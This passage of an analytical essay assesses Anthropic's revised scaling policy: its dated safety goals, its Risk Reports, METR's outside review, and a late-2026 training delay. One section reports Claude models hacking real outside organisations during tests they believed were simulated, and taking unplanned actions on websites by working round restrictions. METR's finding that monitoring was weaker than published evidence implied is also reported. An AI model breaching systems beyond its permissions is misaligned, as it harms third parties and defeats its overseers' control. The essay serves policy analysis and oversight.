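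Neither event shows that level 3 caused the neglect. Growing companies overlook things. Karnofsky also believes the policy led Anthropic to expand its security capacity faster than it otherwise would have. Level 3 may have increased the total security effort while directing too much of it at one kind of theft. Karnofsky offers less evidence of crowding out for level 4. He says the upper levels distorted day-to-day planning, but he names no project that Anthropic would have finished without them.

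### The critics' reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, was among the critics of the rewrite. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new text as leaving almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, but it also decides which arguments are good. Mowshowitz sympathises with a company that cannot list every line it won't cross, but he thinks it is a bad sign if the company cannot name any.

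Karnofsky answers that rigid promises can also bind a company to the wrong action, and that employees who think a rule is unreasonable will follow its letter and ignore its purpose. He adds that companies that care little about risk would drop such a promise once it became burdensome. He concedes the critics' main point, that the flexibility that lets a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. He hopes outsiders will compare what companies publish and put pressure on those that do badly.

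GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, takes a position between the two in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't keep. But 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and GovAI fears that some will treat the change as permission to weaken their own without adding anything in return.

The critics are right about the wording, but whether Anthropic does less as a result depends on what replaced the old levels. There is now most of a year's evidence on that.

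### Goals with dates

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress and not to weaken a goal merely because it couldn't meet it. The dates apply whether or not any model has become more dangerous, so outsiders can see when Anthropic misses one.

The table combines the current list from Anthropic (2026) with the archive in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). It shows the situation after a large update on 19 October.

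| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two under way by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; no further goal set |
| Estimate what a highly isolated research system would take | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met, by Anthropic's assessment |
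| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should act | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly done |
| Find ways round its own weapons filters better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate attacks by users automatically | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
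| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Fix most of a long list of general security weaknesses | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with two areas added |

Anthropic's most convincing success was meeting its goal of beating outside testers, because it had said in advance how it would measure this. The company pays outsiders who find ways round its filters. It gave its automated system the same eight questions these testers had faced, on three generations of filters, which made 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took a day or two to do work that had taken people weeks or months.

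The isolated research system is more relevant to level 4, since it is meant to show what work would be like under protection against the world's best-funded attackers. Anthropic delayed it by four and a half months to prioritise the general security improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two. By October, Anthropic had built prototypes to measure how much such a system would slow researchers down and had begun to introduce some of the controls, but had done little on physical security.

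Anthropic made progress towards level 4's aims after it removed level 4. That fits Karnofsky's view that people work better on achievable steps, although by then the company also had more money and faced more public scrutiny. In the delay, a nearer commitment displaced a more distant one, the reverse of what critics of distant goals usually allege.

The constitution goal ended less well. Anthropic kept the constitution up to date and tested its models' behaviour against it. It also tried out its methods on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave, but less thoroughly than planned. A check of the training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date while it considered what would work better. Since October its Roadmap has had dated goals for security, monitoring and policy but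 none for *alignment*, the work of getting models to behave as their developers intend.

The dates may also be too late. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its broadest security goal is not due until July 2027. Anthropic alone grades its progress, using a full version of the Roadmap that its staff and directors can read but the public cannot.

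### Risk Reports and METR's review

Anthropic must also publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months, setting out what its models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Under the old levels, the company had to show that it met a standard, but now it is supposed to describe whatever risk it finds. Karnofsky expects this change to reduce the pressure to reach a convenient conclusion.

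One good sign that this works is that Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap in its second Risk Report, in August 2026, and corrected the first report. It raised its rating of the risk from its models in February from very low to low, because it had not considered the contractors' platforms at all. It added that the discovery made other unknown problems of the same kind more likely.

An outside review by METR, published on 20 October 2026, was harsher. It assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise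 in risk. After reading non-public examples, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

METR's findings are a problem for the new system because someone who read only the public report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was. They also show why outside review is worth having. The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic said in February that its models had not reached that point but that it was already running trial reviews. Karnofsky explains that a firm future requirement was meant to push the company to get experience early. In this case a distant threshold seems to have encouraged preparation, perhaps because an outside review is far less burdensome than a pause.

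### Break-ins that no tier covered

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three outside organisations. Staff discovered this by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By September the company had disclosed a fourth case. The models were being tested on hacking and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic saw "motivated reasoning" in one of them, Mythos 5, which kept treating its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless and misaligned, but found no attempt to conceal it.

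In October Anthropic reported more cases in which Claude had taken unplanned actions on real websites, usually by working round a restriction. The company then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

None of the policy's four thresholds is specifically about hacking, whereas OpenAI has a tier for it. The closest is the threshold for misaligned models in sensitive settings, which covers sabotage that would permanently and substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe. A few break-ins during badly isolated tests fall well short of that. Even if Anthropic had applied this threshold, its plan for that case is to describe its monitoring and the level of risk in the next report. Keeping the old levels would not have helped either, because the upper thresholds Anthropic had added in 2025 dealt with weapons and automated research.

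Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless stopped training in some environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened its isolated test systems. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams temporarily stopped developing new features. Fortune reports that some people in the industry credited an open letter from staff for this pause and OpenAI's. As at OpenAI, accidents and public pressure led to faster action than the tiers had.

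### The November delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would begin pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November. The company was also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. For 14 days after training each such model, it would not use the model for research into more capable successors, though safety research could go ahead.

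In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls these steps voluntary and unilateral. The policy did not require them. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve alignment and the protection of model weights, and that no incident had prompted it. Dozens of employees had already moved to this work, and more than 100 others were to follow.

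The break-ins probably still contributed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that began the series, Amodei (2026) had given two reasons for slowing down. One was AI's growing part in building its own successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and he wrote that every leading company should behave as if that had happened to it.

The first of those reasons is also the subject of the policy's highest threshold, which Anthropic may have been close to crossing. Anthropic would count the threshold as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI were plausibly responsible for doubling the rate of progress, so that one year brought as much improvement as two had before. If extra computing power and better methods normally make models nine times more efficient to train in a year, a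 doubled rate would make them about 81 times (9 × 9) more efficient.

WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. This estimate resembles Anthropic's threshold but covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's definition uses overall capability and compares it with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. The two measures could easily lead to different conclusions about whether the threshold has been crossed. This is the sort of uncertain case in which Karnofsky says the old policy put pressure on people to say no.

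Under version 3.4, concluding that the threshold had been met would have led to a delay only if Anthropic was clearly ahead of everyone else. Anthropic would mainly have had to finish its Roadmap projects and submit its reports to outside review. The threshold therefore did not trigger the delay or the 14-day wait, though it may have influenced them by identifying automated research as the danger to prepare for.

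The delay also complicates the competitive argument for version 3.0, because Anthropic slowed down alone nine months after saying that it couldn't promise to. Six weeks is much shorter than the years that level 4 might have required, though, and Anthropic chose when the delay began and can end it when it is satisfied. A company may find it easier to take a short pause that it controls than to honour an open-ended commitment to pause that it made years earlier.

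Outsiders can't easily tell what this pause amounted to. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule or can check when training begins. It grants that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its 26 October share filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the step but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published it, estimates that the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

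Amodei now wants a law that would stop any company from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Many people thought Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own in 2023. A law that applied to every company would answer the objection that pausing alone only helps less careful rivals, but Congress or a regulator would still have to specify the safeguards that Anthropic never finalized for level 4.
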